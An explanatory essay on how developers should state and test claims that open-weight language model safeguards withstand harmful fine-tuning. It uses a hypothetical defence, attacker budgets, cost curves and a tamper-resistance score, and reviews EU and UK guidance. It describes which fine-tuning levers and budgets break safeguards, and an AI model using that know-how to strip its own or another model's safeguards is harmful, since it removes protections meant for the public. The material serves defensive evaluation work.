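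The claim should name the harmfulness test used, because different tests agree only moderately. Hossain and colleagues found that increases in their main harmfulness score after tampering correlated at 0.54 to 0.71 with increases in three other harmfulness scores. Capability tests agreed better. When an attack lowered the main exam score by at least 10 per cent, each of four other capability scores also fell by at least 10 per cent in 79 to 89 per cent of cases.

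An attacker's data matters most for safeguards that rely on the model lacking certain knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) that users can get around such safeguards by supplying the missing knowledge through fine-tuning or while the model is running. A developer who has tested only with published papers should say so.

### One defence, two claims

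Suppose a developer invents a defence called Latch and installs it on a model with 8 billion weights. A weak claim might read:

> Latch makes language models resistant to fine-tuning. After 1,000 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the protected model still refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests.

A reader can conclude very little from this. The learning rate may have been so low that an unprotected model would also have refused 95 per cent of the requests. The protected model may refuse because it can no longer answer anything, or its safeguards may fail at step 1,001.

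A complete claim for the same defence might read:

> Latch trains this model to refuse requests for help with malicious software. An attack succeeds if the altered model scores above 0.3 for harmfulness on 500 new requests and still solves at least 40 per cent of a standard set of programming problems, of which the released model solves 50 per cent. The attacker has the weights and knows how Latch works. The attacker may use up to 10,000 harmful examples and any harmless text, choose any optimizer and settings, train any of the weights, and rewrite the weights before training in ways that preserve the model's outputs. The budget is $200 of computing at $2.50 per processor-hour, including failed runs. The claim does not cover merging the model with others or altering its activations while it runs. In 205 attacks from five families, two of which the developer first used after finishing Latch,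 the highest harmfulness score among models that still solved at least 40 per cent of the problems was 0.24. Without Latch, the cheapest successful attack cost $1.

The second claim sounds less impressive but is much more informative. Latch seems to raise the cost of an attack at least two-hundredfold, but a cost of $200 would not stop the lone professional RAND describes, who has up to $10,000 to spend. A company worried about careless customers might still find the protection useful, although it should also ask for tests on ordinary fine-tuning jobs. A reader concerned about biological threats can see from the claim that Latch was not designed to address them.

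Other researchers also know what would refute the claim. A successful attack that costs $150 and uses 5,000 harmful examples would refute it. One that uses 50,000 examples would not, though it might show that Latch is of limited use. Carlini and colleagues likewise hold that an attack outside the stated threat model can be valuable research but does not break the defence.

The evidence is stated separately because it is weaker than the claim. The claim covers every attack within the budget, but the developer has tried only 205 of them.

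### What each test checks

| Part of the test | Assumption it checks |
|---|---|
| Attack the same model without the defence | The attack works, so its failure is due to the defence |
| Search over attack settings | The attack did not fail because of badly chosen settings |
| Repeat runs with different random seeds | The result was not luck |
| Keep some attack families out of development | Protection extends beyond the attacks the developer prepared for |
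| Plot the results against the budget | The verdict does not depend on where the tester stopped |
| Double the attacker's effort | The search was thorough enough |

The undefended model should differ from the released one only in the defence. If Latch also includes extra training on programming, for example, the undefended model needs that training too. Carlini and colleagues recommend removing only the parts meant to provide security and attacking what remains. If the attack still fails, something other than the defence is probably obstructing it.

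The search has to be repeated for each model, because the settings that work best against an undefended model may work poorly against Latch. If 5 per cent of the settings in the search range would break a safeguard, 40 settings chosen at random would miss all of them 13 per cent of the time, and 80 would miss them all 1.7 per cent of the time. A guided search should do better, unless the defence makes the signal guiding it unreliable.

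Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a defence only with the attacks used in training, since it can overfit to them. The attack families kept out of development also have to differ in kind. Testing with two versions of LoRA that have slightly different settings would reveal little about an attack that edits weights without training. If the developer sees that Latch fails against a held-out family and changes Latch in response, that family has become part of development, so the next test needs a new one, preferably chosen by someone else.

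The results belong on a cost curve, a plot of harmfulness and capability against the amount of training. For a claim about a budget, the most useful version plots

$$h(c)=\max\{\,H(A(\theta)) : \text{cost}(A)\le c,\ U(A(\theta))\ge u\,\},$$

the highest harmfulness $H$ that any attack $A$ costing at most $c$ can produce in a model that still has capability $U$ of at least $u$. This curve can never fall, because an attacker with more money can still run the cheaper attack. Harmfulness may well fall during a single run, so the tester has to check the model at intermediate points and keep the worst result. The measured curve is a lower bound on the true one.

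Carlini and colleagues recommend extending such curves until the attack always succeeds. For fine-tuning, that means training until the safeguard breaks and reporting the cost. Since enough training can undo any safeguard, a curve that stays flat at every budget probably indicates a faulty attack. If the safeguard is strong, the tester may run out of money first and can then report only that breaking it costs more than the amount spent.

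Their rule that an image counts as vulnerable if any attack succeeds on it, even if different images require different attacks, is harder to apply to fine-tuning. An attacker who wants to publish one altered model has to choose one attack for all requests, so the relevant figure is the average harm across requests from the single most damaging attack. The exception is a claim that also covers attackers who keep several altered models and use whichever answers each request best.

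### Doubling the attacker's effort

The doubling check that Carlini and colleagues recommend is harder to interpret for fine-tuning than for images. An image attack has a fixed limit on how much the picture may change, so extra iterations only search the same set more thoroughly, and success should level off. Extra fine-tuning updates also let the attacker reach models that a shorter run could not, so success at 2,000 updates does not refute a claim that covers only 1,000.

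Stating the budget in money makes it easier to separate these effects. For Latch, the tester might try 40 settings in each family at $5 a run. The tester can then double the number of settings to check whether the search was thorough enough, and double the length of each run to check whether the runs were too short. The longer runs cost $10 each, well within what one attacker can afford. If either change raises the highest harmfulness, the tester stopped too early. An attacker might also spend the whole $200 on one long run, so the test should include some of those. The 205 attacks are 40 short runs and one long run from each of the five families. Testing up to $400 shows how quickly protection fades beyond the claimed budget, which matters because attackers can read the claim too.

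Even when an attack's success levels off, a different attack may do better. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) gives an example from image classification. Fifty iterations of a standard attack cut a defended classifier's accuracy to 20 per cent, and 250 iterations cut it to 10 per cent. More iterations made no difference, so the attack would have passed the doubling test at that point. But repeating the attack three times on each image lowered accuracy to 7 per cent, and another attack, which started from images far from the original and worked back towards it, lowered accuracy to zero.

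### The tamper resistance integral

A cost curve contains a lot of information, and people who compare many models may want a single number. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose the tamper resistance integral (TRI):

$$\text{TRI}=\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt.$$

Here $t$ is the number of updates so far and $T$ is the length of the attack. Safety is the share of hazardous biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. Dahlgren and Muhamed attack each model for 500 updates, test it every 100 updates, and average over four attacks with different training data. Their published scores range from 0.145 to 0.358, which only makes sense if they also divide the integral by $T$, making the score an average over the run.

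The integral reflects how long a model resists the attack, which a test at the end does not. A model that stays safe for 400 updates is harder to attack than one that fails after 50, even if both end up in the same state. Multiplying safety by capability at each moment also prevents a model from scoring well by being safe but useless early on and capable but unsafe later.

An average over attacks can hide the most effective one. A model that scores 0.5 under three attacks and 0.1 under the fourth averages 0.4, the same as a model that scores 0.4 under all four. An attacker who knows about the fourth attack will use it. Averaging over time has a similar effect. A model that scores 0.5 for 400 updates and 0.1 for the last 100 averages 0.42, but the attacker keeps the final version, which scores 0.1. An average can still indicate how much searching an attacker might need, so Hossain and colleagues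 report it separately from the worst case.

The product of safety and capability can also be the same for a dangerous model and a useless one. It is 0.21 for a model with safety of 0.3 and capability of 0.7, which is dangerous, and for a model with safety of 0.75 and capability of 0.28, which is useless to the attacker. A self-destructing defence that works as intended would therefore get a low score.

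TAR came last of the 11 models, with average safety of 0.917 and capability of 0.144. Guessing on four-option questions would give a safety score of 0.75, so TAR answered the hazardous questions much less accurately than guessing would. It probably often failed to give a valid answer, so its safety score is weak evidence of how much hazardous knowledge it retained.

The best model with a built-in defence scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for an undefended model. This difference is too small to support Dahlgren and Muhamed's claim that the defended model outperformed the baseline. Changing the batch size from 8 to 4 changed the undefended model's score by 0.022, over four times as much. The two models also came from different versions of Llama. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model with no special defence against tampering, scored highest. A model can score well because it is capable and knows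 little about hazardous biology, so a fair test must compare the same model with and without the defence. All the attacks used one learning rate, although this setting made a large difference to TAR in the tests by Rosati and colleagues.

### Which attacker do institutions and developers assume?

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to models that pose what EU law calls systemic risk. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code is voluntary. Developers who sign it promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and that take account of how they release the model. The code lists fine-tuning attacks as an example of such pressure, both in that commitment and in its rules for testing safeguards. Evaluators must be at least as able as relevant misusers to draw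 out what a model can do.

These provisions set no figures for the attacker's money, data or computing, so developers have to derive them from their own risk scenarios. The code is more specific about theft. It requires developers to name the kinds of attackers that their protection against weight theft is meant to stop, but this duty ends once they publish the weights. The chapter's provision on safeguards does not require developers to name the fine-tuning attackers that the safeguards should withstand, even though publishing the weights makes such attacks easy.

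Other parts of the code would support better claims. Evaluators should get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, which they need to compare the defended model with an undefended one. Developers must also describe foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing the model would no longer hold. For an open-weight model, one such condition could be a fall in the price of computing.

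The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step" for open releases. It ranks filtering the training data and auditing with full access to the model as the two most important techniques. It doesn't specify a budget for the attacker either.

OpenAI has been more explicit than most developers about the attacker's resources. Its worst-case study of gpt-oss assumed a seven-figure computing budget. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of language models released between January and October 2025, and found that only the gpt-oss documentation described tests under tampering. They found no mention of training for tamper resistance for any of the ten families, or for the six image and video generators they examined. They caution that developers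 may have done work they did not report. Later releases may also be better documented.

Casper and colleagues recommend that developers publish their evaluations and methods in a standard form, and that testers also examine methods other than fine-tuning. Merging models, deleting some of their weights and storing weights less precisely can weaken safeguards, but researchers have not yet studied these methods as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant models. Casper and colleagues also warn that without common tests, developers may be tempted to add superficial safeguards that do well on whichever test they choose. Some large developers of open models make outside checks harder by not consistently protecting good-faith researchers from legal action.

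### Is broad testing worth the cost?

A developer could object that such testing has no end. Every combination of data, optimizer, learning rate and weights is a possible attack, and Casper and colleagues agree that testing them all would take too much computing. A developer who spends heavily on testing and finds no successful attack still can't promise that the safeguard holds.

The cost is easy to exaggerate, though. Testing Latch would cost $1,000 for the 200 short runs and $1,000 for the five long ones. Repeating them all on the undefended model would bring the total to $4,000, while training a model of that size from scratch would cost about $53,000 at the same prices. For a model with 70 billion weights, the same runs would cost about $35,000 and training roughly $4 million. Salaries and repeated rounds of testing would add to this, and testing a claim with a $10,000 budget would cost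 much more. But many defences will fail early, and one successful attack is enough to refute a claim, so a tester can start with the cheapest attacks and save the expensive ones for defences that survive.

Experience with image models suggests that a small, varied set of attacks can expose many bad claims. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) tested more than 50 models from 35 published defences with a fixed set of four attacks. Without being adjusted to each defence, the set almost always gave a better estimate of robustness than the original tests. No set of fine-tuning attacks has such a record yet. Once one does, designers may build defences that beat those particular attacks, so testers would still need attacks made for the defence in question.

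Testing can never be complete, which is a good reason to make it easy for others to continue. Carlini and colleagues ask designers to release their code and trained models. In one review they mention, the reviewers spent five times as long rebuilding published defences as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues also count only about one paper that re-evaluates existing defences for every ten that propose new ones.
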